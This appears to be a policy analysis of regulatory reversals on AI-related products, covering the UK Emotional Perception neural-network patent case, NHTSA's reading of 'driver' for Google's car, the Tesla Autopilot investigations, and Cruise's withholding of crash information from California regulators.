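1. interpret the patent claim;
2. identify what the invention actually contributes, or, for an application, what the applicant alleges that it contributes;
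3. ask whether the contribution falls solely within the excluded subject matter;
4. if step 3 has not settled the matter, check whether the contribution is technical.

In the Court of Appeal, nobody disputed what the recommender's claims meant or what it contributed, so Birss concentrated on the last two steps. He held that the program recommends files and does not make the computer run better. The system sends the user a file, as any file transfer does, and differs only in that the file is a better recommendation. The file is better because of how the music strikes a listener, which Birss regarded as a matter of aesthetics and therefore not technical. He added that the result would probably be the same if the weights were a mathematical method and not a program.

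Mann had applied the same test to the same file as the other judge, in case he was wrong about programs. He accepted that a file leaving the computer was an effect in the outside world, and that this effect was technical given the purpose and method of choosing the file.

In *Interim Guidance From The UK IPO On Computer-implemented Inventions*, patent attorney Harkness (2026) identified a flaw in the *Aerotel* test that may have contributed to such disagreements. Examiners applied the test before considering whether an invention was new, but they could not know what the invention contributed without knowing what already existed.

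### A program, but not excluded

The European Patent Office (EPO) applies the same Article 52, but one of its appeal boards rejected *Aerotel* in November 2006, the month after the British judgment. The board preferred the "any hardware" approach, under which a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. In 2021 the Enlarged Board, the EPO's highest appeal body, endorsed this approach in decision G 1/19.

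The UK Supreme Court held that British courts should follow the Enlarged Board unless convinced that it is wrong, and did not think G 1/19 was wrong. Under the Convention, being an invention, being new and involving an inventive step are separate requirements. The *Aerotel* test mixed them together by using what was new about something to decide whether it was an invention. The court unanimously dropped the test after almost twenty years, while accepting that the change might be disruptive.

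The recommender easily passes the "any hardware" test because its claims refer to a database, a communications network and a user device, all of which require hardware. The Supreme Court agreed with the UKIPO that a neural network is a program, a point on which the lower courts had disagreed, but it allowed the company's appeal because the claims were not to a program "as such".

None of this depended on new facts about the recommender or about neural networks. The Enlarged Board had already decided G 1/19 when Thorpe refused the application in 2022, though he and Mann had to apply *Aerotel* because it was a Court of Appeal precedent. The application brought the dispute between the British courts and the EPO to the Supreme Court, but that dispute was about software in general and began more than twelve years before anyone applied for this patent.

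### The argument moves to the word "technical"

An invention that clears the "any hardware" hurdle must also involve an inventive step, meaning that it would not have been obvious to a skilled person. Before examiners assess this, they now carry out what the Enlarged Board called the intermediate step. They examine each feature of the claim and keep only those that contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole. The rest cannot support an inventive step. A feature that looks non-technical by itself can still count if it helps to solve a technical problem.

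For the recommender, the result of this step depends mostly on the training method, which makes distances between sounds match distances between descriptions of how music feels. The applicant presented this method as new, whereas the database, the network connection and the user's device are technical but ordinary. If the training method counts as technical, an examiner must ask whether it was obvious. Otherwise, the applicant has little left on which to base an inventive step.

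The Supreme Court declined to decide the point because no British authority had ever applied the intermediate step and the parties had not argued it in detail. It sent the case back to the UKIPO. On May 28, 2026, an examiner there found no inventive step because the technical features were already known and the new features were not technical, the patent firm GJE reported in *Emotional Perception*. Another firm, D Young & Co, reported that the examiner found nothing in the application that the company might use to amend its claims. The EPO had objected to the company's related European applications for a similar reason. Leeming noted that the EPO had disregarded the features concerned with meaning as non-technical, although the company obtained patents in the United States and Japan.

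Attorneys from the firm Marks & Clerk observed the hearing on August 4, where the company argued that this particular training objective is technical because it connects what listeners perceive to measurable characteristics of the signal and produces a better search. The company did not argue that all machine learning is technical.

The UKIPO answered with the example of a lender that trains a similar network on people's court judgments and past loan applications, to replace the officer who decides whether to lend. If the company said this network was technical too, it would be claiming that software for an ordinary business decision was technical. If it said the network was not technical, the training objective could not be what made the recommender technical, and the reason would have to be the kind of data or the use of the result.

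Marks & Clerk saw problems with both alternatives. Patent offices readily accept sound and images as technical data, but translation software can be technical even though it handles text, and software that judges the emotions an image arouses may not be. If the use determines whether software is technical, patent offices could treat two identical systems differently because one is used in medicine and the other in finance.

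World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026) reported on October 2 that the hearing officer had refused Emotional Perception's patent. He insisted that his reasoning was in line with the Supreme Court's judgment. The company's counsel accused the UKIPO of "archaic thinking", and the company may appeal again.

The UKIPO had told the Supreme Court that *Aerotel* and the European approach lead to the same result. The court answered that this could not be proved and would not be a reason to keep *Aerotel* anyway. The office has now reached the same result under both approaches for this invention. The examiner's objection in May also closely resembles Birss's in 2024. Birss thought a better recommendation was a matter of aesthetics and so not a technical contribution, and the examiner thought the new features were not technical and so could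 not support an inventive step.

The Supreme Court's ruling therefore settled the meaning of "program", but whether the recommender deserved a patent now depends on the meaning of "technical", which is similarly difficult to apply. In another application, from the thermal camera maker FLIR, the examiner discarded most of the claimed features as mere presentations of information. A hearing officer new to the case then applied the intermediate step differently, according to Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course for computer implemented inventions* (2026). The Enlarged Board had deliberately left "technical" undefined because it thought that "the notion of technicality needs to remain open". Leaving the term open allows it to cover inventions that nobody has thought of yet, but also gives officials more room to disagree with each other.

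### Guidance that changed within days

These rulings affected other applicants through the UKIPO's guidance to examiners. On November 29, 2023, eight days after Mann's judgment, the office told examiners in *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023) not to use the program exclusion against inventions involving a neural network. It withdrew that instruction on July 25, 2024, six days after the Court of Appeal's judgment. In *Examining patent applications involving artificial neural networks* (2024), it told examiners to treat these inventions like any other software and apply *Aerotel*.

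The office had a strong reason to act quickly. While its appeal was pending, it said the High Court's judgment was "binding on the IPO" until a court decided otherwise, according to Potter Clarkson's *Patenting AI inventions in the UK*. If examiners had kept raising the same objection, they would have refused patents on a ground that a judge had just rejected. Applicants who could afford to appeal could have won, and the others would have gone without patents.

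However, the judgment was an unusually weak basis for a general instruction. It came from a single judge, many lawyers criticized it, and the UKIPO thought it was wrong. Under the instruction, the outcome could also depend on how a claim was worded. Mondaq's *And another thing UK IPO publishes updated AI guidelines* describes guidelines from May 2024 under which a claim to a neural network, its training or its use escaped the program exclusion, but a claim that merely referred to machine learning did not. An applicant who rewrote a claim to take advantage of this had only until July.

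Even during those months, the instruction was more limited than it seemed. *Rational Reaction To Emotional Perception?* (2023), by the law firm Gowling WLG, pointed out that Mann had not ruled on whether the recommender was a mathematical method, so examiners could raise that objection instead. The May guidelines confirmed that they could.

The UKIPO was right to follow each court, since it had no authority to prefer its own view. But it could have told applicants from the start that the answer might change. It did not mention a possible appeal in its November notice, and added a warning only when it updated its wider AI guidelines, which the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys passed on to its members (CIPA, 2024). It could also have offered to postpone decisions for applicants who preferred to wait for the Court of Appeal.

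The office came closer to this in 2026. It gave attorneys informal advice through CIPA, cancelled hearings on *Aerotel* refusals until the applicants had made new written arguments, and indicated that it would probably grant extra time. It published a formal notice only on July 14, five months after the Supreme Court's judgment. It had less choice about the delay than after Mann's ruling, which had needed only one sentence of instruction, because the Supreme Court had left it to develop much of the intermediate step. UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) told examiners to reconsider old *Aerotel* objections when an applicant responded to them. It referred examiners to the EPO's guidelines for help in deciding what is technical, but did not require them to follow those guidelines.

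#### Applicants who never got a search

The people hurt most were probably those whom the UKIPO had turned away under *Aerotel*. When an application clearly failed that test, examiners often declined to search for earlier inventions. A search matters most in the first year, because an applicant has twelve months from the first filing to apply in other countries while keeping the original date. A startup that gets no search in that year must decide whether to pay for foreign applications with no indication from the office of whether its invention is new. Attorneys made this complaint in Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules*.

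After the Supreme Court's judgment, the UKIPO agreed to search any application that passed the "any hardware" test. According to Harkness, applicants whom the office had already refused a search had to ask for one, and it wanted requests only from those still within the twelve months for deciding on foreign filings. Others could ask too, but the search would come too late to help with that decision.

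Some applicants had given up after being refused a search and had missed the deadline for requesting a full examination. They could get two more months, but no further extension was guaranteed. A change in the office's practice was not sufficient reason to restore a lapsed application. An applicant might still succeed by showing that it had always intended to continue, though this would be hard to show if it had decided the case was hopeless. Leeming wrote that the office would not reopen final refusals either.

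Applicants who had narrowed their claims to satisfy *Aerotel* also lost out, though less visibly. Harkness advised them to review pending applications, since some of the limits might no longer be necessary. A company whose patent was close to grant could pay to file a second application divided out of the first.

Incomplete searches may become a problem again. The July notice requires examiners to identify the features that contribute to technical character and make sure the search covers them. Marks & Clerk worried that an examiner who thought a claim was mostly non-technical could once more search very little of it. The firm also noted that the UKIPO had not said whether examiners should decide what is technical before or after they look at earlier inventions, a difficulty similar to one with *Aerotel*.

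### "Driver" in NHTSA's letter to Google

A legal category can fit a new technology just as badly without leading to a series of reversals. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the federal safety standards would apply to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Many of the standards refer to the "driver", which the regulations define as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control system. Google's car had no steering control to sit behind, so under a literal reading it had no driver, and a requirement to put something within the driver's reach or view made no sense.

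NHTSA's chief counsel replied on February 4, 2016 that, for the design Google had described, the agency would treat the self-driving system as the driver, because no human in the car could drive it. This was a bolder reading than either side's in the argument about programs. Birss and the Supreme Court could at least say that weights are instructions, but software does not fit the definition of a driver as a seated occupant.

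NHTSA acknowledged that the new reading did not solve everything. The braking standard required a foot control, and treating the software as the driver did not remove that requirement. For requirements like this, Google would need an exemption or a change to the rules. Zoox still needed an exemption for its robotaxi ten years later.

In 2018, under a new administration, the Department of Transportation kept the reading of "driver", announcing that it would interpret "driver" and "operator" as terms that may include an automated system. NHTSA does not appear to have withdrawn that interpretation since. The position on certification that it abandoned in 2020 was a separate part of the letter that contained the original reading of "driver".

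The letter is weak evidence against the idea that a badly fitting category is enough to cause reversals. Google retired its car without a steering wheel in 2017, so it never had to defend the interpretation in court. Nobody else had much reason to challenge it, because the letter did not by itself allow any vehicle onto the road. Emotional Perception, by contrast, had been refused a patent and could appeal to a series of courts, each with the power to overturn the previous decision.

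## Learning from evidence: the investigations of Tesla's Autopilot

The British judges who disagreed about the music recommender all had the same facts about it. An agency can also reverse itself because it has found out something about the product, which is usually easier to defend than a change of mind about what a word means. Such a reversal is regulatory learning if it meets three conditions:

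- the agency received new information about the product after its first decision;
- this information is what changed its answer;
- its aims stayed the same, including how much risk it tolerates before it acts.

An agency that demands a recall on evidence it would have dismissed a year earlier has become stricter, possibly for good reasons, without learning anything about the car.

### A worked example

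Suppose an agency investigates a driver-assistance system after a single crash. Based on its experience with similar systems, it estimates a 10% chance of a defect. Because recalls are expensive, it acts only when the chance is above 30%, so it closes the case. Over the next few years, it notices a pattern of similar crashes that is six times more likely if the system has a defect than if it doesn't.

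Suppose that 100 of 1,000 such systems are defective, and that the pattern appears in 60% of the defective systems and 10% of the sound ones. Then 60 defective systems and 90 sound ones have the pattern, so 60 of the 150 systems with the pattern, or 40%, are defective. That is above the 30% threshold, so the agency should now act. Its earlier decision not to act was also right, given the evidence it had then.

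The threshold stayed at 30% throughout. If a new administrator had lowered it to 5%, the agency would have acted without any new crashes, and the reversal would have been a change of policy.

A first decision can also rest on bad data. Suppose the agency starts with a 40% chance of a defect, but then calculates that crashes fell after the company introduced the system. It thinks such a fall is six times as likely without a defect as with one, which lowers the chance to 10%, so it closes the case. Two years later, somebody finds a mistake that makes the calculation worthless, and the chance returns to 40%. The agency changes its answer again, but this time nothing new has happened on the roads. Its first decision was a mistake it could have avoided by checking the calculation, unless the company had withheld the facts it needed.

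NHTSA has never published probabilities like these for Tesla's Autopilot, but it has reversed its position on whether the system keeps drivers attentive enough. Its first investigation also included a badly flawed calculation, so the case has elements of both stories.

### The first investigation, 2016 to 2017

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and its steering feature is called Autosteer. On May 7, 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, but he neither braked nor steered. The car's automatic emergency brakes did not react either.

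NHTSA opened an investigation on June 28, 2016 and closed it on January 19, 2017. It covered 43,781 cars. The simpler issue was the automatic emergency brakes. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about theirs, and none had designed them to respond to crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA concluded that the Tesla's brakes had worked as designed.

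Keeping the driver attentive was a harder problem. Autopilot checked for attention mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a visual warning, sounded a chime after 15 seconds and a more pronounced one after another 10, and began to slow the car 5 seconds later. In September 2016, during the investigation, Tesla added a "strikeout", which disables Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver doesn't respond adequately to the warnings.

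NHTSA examined Tesla's responsibility as well as the driver's. It cited a 1975 court ruling that misuse can be a defect if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it, and ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep. NHTSA concluded that the company's measures appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk from such misuse.

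NHTSA closed the case in 2017 because it had not identified a "safety-related defect trend". It added that closing was not a finding "that no safety-related defect exists", and it reserved the right to act later. Because of this disclaimer, a later finding of a defect would contradict only part of NHTSA's decision, the conclusion that Tesla had done enough about inattentive drivers.

### The 40% fall in crashes

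NHTSA also compared how often airbags deployed before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, and reported that the crash rate had dropped by "almost 40 percent", from about 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles. This figure attracted far more attention than the disclaimer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted it the same day, and Tesla cited it again in March 2018, after another driver died with Autopilot engaged.

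In May 2018 NHTSA distanced itself from the figure, Insurance Journal reported. The agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", and said it had not checked whether Autosteer was on when the cars crashed. It had only wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have been a reason to investigate further.

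The calculation was unreliable even for that purpose. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017 and sued for it in June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that disclosure would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. The government's lawyers released the data in November 2018, after the court issued an opinion against the agency. The company published its reanalysis in 2019 as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

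The main problem was missing mileage. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so NHTSA needed to know each car's mileage when Tesla installed Autosteer. For many cars, Tesla had supplied only the last reading before installation and the next one after it. If those readings were 1,000 and 9,000 miles, NHTSA counted 1,000 miles as "before" and started counting "after" at 9,000, leaving out the 8,000 miles in between. If the earlier reading was missing, NHTSA counted any crashes before installation but no miles.

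The table shows how many cars had each problem. "Crashes" here means crashes in which an airbag deployed.

| Mileage data for the car | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
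| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's crash rates, 1.3 before installation and 0.8 after. But the earlier rate was too high, because 18 of the 86 crashes it included involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles before installation.

For the 8,881 cars with a gap, the missing miles were 2.6 times the miles that NHTSA counted before installation. The crash rate of these cars rose by about 60% after installation if owners drove all the missing miles before it, but fell by about three quarters if they drove them all afterwards. The data do not show which is closer to the truth. However, Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were concentrated among cars with few recorded miles before installation, so the crash rate before installation was probably inflated more than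 the rate after it.

Only the 5,714 cars in the top row had complete data, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer is dangerous. These cars were 13% of the total and may not have been typical of the rest. They had only 96 crashes, so a standard margin of error runs from a rise of about 4% to one of about 140%. The company also found, implausibly, that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed, and warned that it could not judge whether the data were reliable. NHTSA had not asked Tesla about similar cars without Autopilot, so there was no comparison to show how crash rates would have changed without Autosteer.

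Both the 40% fall and the 59% rise include miles that people drove with Autopilot switched off, so neither measures the safety of Autopilot in use. Tesla objected that the reanalysis covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by 2019, according to Claims Journal. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the figure that Tesla had been citing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, attributed the mistake to an overworked agency's "back of the envelope calculation" that "took on greater significance than anyone intended it to".

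It is unclear how much the mistake affected the decision to close the case. NHTSA left the 40% fall out of its conclusions, and if it was only looking for a warning sign, the fall was not why it cleared Autopilot. But a correct analysis might have given it one, since the crash rate rose in the only cars with complete data. NHTSA also had little evidence that the strikeout worked. Tesla had introduced it only four months before the case closed, and the airbag and mileage data ended in July 2016, before drivers had it.

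### The second investigation, 2021 to 2024

On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened another investigation of Autopilot. It had counted eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas on Autopilot hit police or other emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes the sixteen crashes of this kind that the agency had examined by June 2022, including some with road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

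Eleven of the sixteen cars had recorded more detailed data. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel leading up to the crash, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of them had received no warning to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine had received none at all since they last switched Autopilot on.

NHTSA did not have this information in 2017, when it accepted a system that mostly checked for hands on the wheel. These drivers had passed the check and still failed to react. The strikeout could not have helped much either, because it penalizes drivers who ignore warnings, and most of these drivers had received hardly any.

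NHTSA went on to review 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489 of them, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, which left 467. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing document of April 25, 2024, divides these into three groups:

- in 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard;
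- in 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions;
- in 111, the driver's own steering switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car left the road.

Thirteen of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten in 19, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). One fatal crash, in Warrenton, Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled the one in Williston: a Model Y at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. In 2017 NHTSA had emphasized that emergency brakes were not built for such crashes, but it now emphasized that an attentive driver could have avoided the trailer and that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

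NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. In 2017 it had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation.

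NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings that began on October 16, 2023, according to its later letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On December 12, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA based its conclusion largely on how the 467 crashes happened, because it could not calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla received data mostly from crashes serious enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA also could not simply compare the number of reports about each manufacturer, because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas most of the other companies rely mainly on customers to tell them. The 467 crashes therefore do not show that Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. But how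 they happened is a sounder basis for finding a defect than the comparison of crash rates in 2017 was for reassurance, since a system can prevent many crashes and still have a design fault that leads to others.

### Checking the remedy

Tesla's remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective. It had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But on the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a new one into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA also tested updated cars with the camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA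 questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

In 2017 the agency accepted a recent Tesla update as part of its reason for closing the case. By 2024 it was testing a Tesla update and counting the crashes that followed. It does not appear to have announced a result.

NHTSA's more recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving, which also responds to traffic lights and signs but still requires the driver's constant supervision. In October 2024 the agency began to examine crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect that the cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla has since updated the software,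 but by Tesla's own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA then expanded this investigation to 3.2 million cars and moved it to an engineering analysis, a stage it must complete before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and covers about 2.9 million cars. In March 2026, Electrek reported 58 incidents in that investigation and noted a further inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes. In April, NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move their cars by phone, because the reported crashes had caused only minor damage and no injuries (Field, 2026, *NHTSA Closes Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature*).

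NHTSA still investigates individual crashes. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told the sheriff's office that driver assistance was on, but a Tesla executive said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. NHTSA's investigation of the crash is one of nearly 50 special crash investigations since 2016 in which it suspected that a Tesla was using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

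### What changed NHTSA's answer

The additional crashes are the most obvious explanation for the reversal on Autopilot, and NHTSA gave them as its reason. But the agency also had new leaders, a new source of data, and critics who had been warning it for years.

NHTSA gained a new source of evidence on June 29, 2021, when it ordered manufacturers to report crashes in which a Level 2 driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. These reports can reveal a link to driver assistance that nobody at the scene would notice. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, describes a Model Y that left a Missouri interstate in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla reported to NHTSA that it was on. Tesla redacted its account of how the crash happened, so the public still couldn't learn much from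 the report.

NHTSA opened the second investigation only six weeks after the order, and most of the crashes that prompted it had happened before the order, so the order does not explain why the investigation began. It mattered more as the investigation grew, because 510 of the 956 crashes were reported under it. NHTSA wrote that these led to similar conclusions to the other 446, which it had studied in more depth. Those 446 included nine of the thirteen fatal crashes it counted against Autopilot. NHTSA would probably have found the defect without the order, though perhaps later and with less confidence.

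The investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility depended more on reports made under the order, since NHTSA opened it after receiving four of them. But Tesla told NHTSA that limits in the company's internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, also examined the Williston crash. In 2017 its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "system safeguards were lacking" and that Autopilot had given the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention. NHTSA reached a similar conclusion in 2024, but it already knew in 2017 that drivers could use Autosteer on roads where Tesla's manual told them not to. The NTSB did not have to establish a defect, so it could reasonably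 criticize the design after one crash while NHTSA waited for a pattern. Still, its criticism shows that NHTSA could have suspected the problem much earlier.

There is less evidence that the reanalysis of the crash rates had any effect. NHTSA said in 2019 that it was reviewing the work "with interest", but it did not open a new investigation of Autopilot for another two and a half years. When it explained why it had opened that investigation, it did not mention the reanalysis.

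The timing fits a change of leadership better. President Biden took office in January 2021, and NHTSA issued the reporting order and opened the investigation within seven months. In 2022, NHTSA still counted ten crashes as grounds for opening the investigation. Six of them had happened before 2021, so the previous leadership could have seen a pattern forming. But the other four happened between February and July 2021, which would have given any leadership a stronger reason to act.

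New leadership explains the finding itself less well. Stephen Ridella, a senior official at NHTSA, approved both the closing of the first investigation in 2017 and the expansion of the second in 2022. The legal standard also stayed the same, since NHTSA held both times that foreseeable misuse can be a defect. Under President Trump's second administration, the agency opened the investigation of traffic violations and expanded the one into poor visibility. NHTSA therefore seems to have reversed its decision on Autopilot mostly because it learned from crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel, although new leadership may have led it to investigate sooner.

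## When the applicant holds the information: the Cruise permits

NHTSA got much of its information about Autopilot from Tesla, including the incomplete mileage data behind the mistaken 40% figure. Agencies that regulate AI products often depend on companies in this way. A driverless car films a crash from several angles and logs what its software did, but the recordings belong to the company, and outsiders have only fragments. In October 2023, when NHTSA began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two injury reports from the company and two more incidents from videos on public websites, and it did not know how many others there were.

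A crash can show an agency in this position that the product is flawed, for example that its software misjudges certain collisions, or that the firm leaves things out of its reports. A flaw in the product is a single hazard that a software update may remove, but an omission casts doubt on everything else the firm has reported. Suppose a firm reports five minor crashes in a year. If it left out half of its crashes, there were actually ten, and the agency can't tell from the reports alone. Once the agency catches one omission, it has reason to worry that there were others, even though the cars are no more dangerous than before.

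An applicant withholds information when it has a fact that matters to an official decision but does not pass it on. It may have hidden the fact or not realized that it mattered. In Cruise's case, there is dispute about which of these happened and how much the withheld information contributed to the company losing its permits.

### The approval of August 2023

In June 2022, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) first let Cruise charge for driverless rides, on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. That December, Cruise asked to expand the paid service to the whole city at all hours. The commissioners approved this 3 to 1 on August 10, 2023, along with a similar request from Waymo. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) pointed out, both companies could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco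 at any hour.

San Francisco's transportation agencies and its disability office had objected. Between late May and the end of 2022, 911 callers reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had blocked buses and light rail vehicles, and the city also described cars running over a fire hose and entering emergency scenes. The city wanted the commission to keep the expanded service out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps. It also wanted the public to see performance data before any expansion.

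The California Public Utilities Commission agreed that such incidents were hazardous. But in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), it called the city's reports "anecdotes" and did not think they were strong enough evidence to change its conclusions. Its 2020 rules required a passenger safety plan but set no standard for how well the cars had to drive. The commission considered driving performance a matter for the DMV, and for the same reason it refused to limit the service's hours or fleet size.

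The city had also calculated, from four crashes in an estimated 790,000 miles, that Cruise's cars were in injury crashes far more often than the average human driver. The commission replied that the sample was too small, that three of the four cars had a safety driver on board, and that in three cases another vehicle had rear-ended the Cruise car. This was a fair objection. With only four crashes, a standard margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

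However, the commission had little more evidence when it described Cruise's safety record as good. The company had reported only five collisions under its paid driverless permit, none with injuries. The commission wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm, but its appendix describes a June 2022 crash involving a driverless Cruise car, after which people in both vehicles were treated for "allegedly minor injuries". Commissioner John Reynolds, who welcomed the approval, acknowledged in the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) that "we do not yet have the data" to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

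Within days, two Cruise cars were in collisions, and the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, Smart Cities Dive reported. On September 11 the city asked the commission to reconsider its vote. Six weeks later the commission had not acted on it, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023).

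### What officials learned about the crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. The car then started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour.

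Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Cruise reported that the software had correctly tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan, but had then classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map contributed to the attempt to pull over.

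The most detailed account of what Cruise did next comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with the commission (Cruise 2024). Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had hired the firm to write it. The lawyers interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators.

According to the report, an engineer told colleagues about the dragging in the company's chat channel at 3:45 a.m. on October 3. By 6:28 a.m. Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed it. More than 100 employees had received the information before the company's first meeting with officials that morning. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. The employees who briefed officials planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They would answer questions about the dragging but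 would not bring it up.

The table shows how this worked out on October 3.

| Officials | Time | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Asked nothing about it, probably because of a bad internet connection |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Saw the video only up to the impact, but received the full copy within hours |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; received a copy on October 13 |
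| CPUC, by phone | About 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; received a copy on October 19 |
| City transit, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | Saw the full video several times and asked about the car's second movement |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at that meeting told the lawyers that they had shown the full video, although several remembered it freezing. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the matter. The Cruise employee who made the phone call says that he offered to show the CPUC the video, but the commission's analyst swore that he did not.

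Quinn Emanuel thought the dispute over the DMV's video was beside the point, because nobody from Cruise told the department in words that the car had dragged someone. That seems right. The 3:30 meeting shows that officials could understand the video by themselves if it played properly, but Cruise's employees knew about the connection problems in the earlier meetings and didn't follow up.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, which provided much of the evidence about Autopilot, also covers driverless cars. Cruise's first report, due within a day, omitted the dragging. Before the second, due after ten days, a paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian. One said there was none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, and the paralegal filed the same description again. NHTSA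 later asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed each report.

The DMV found out from another government agency. Smart Cities Dive, citing Bloomberg, identified the agency as NHTSA. On October 16, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them. That evening, a Cruise vice president wrote to colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate".

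### The suspension of October 24

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit for commercial driverless service on two grounds (*Order of Suspension*, 2023). The first concerned the product: the cars were not safe for the public, because the second movement indicated that they might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash. The second concerned the firm, which had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing that movement.

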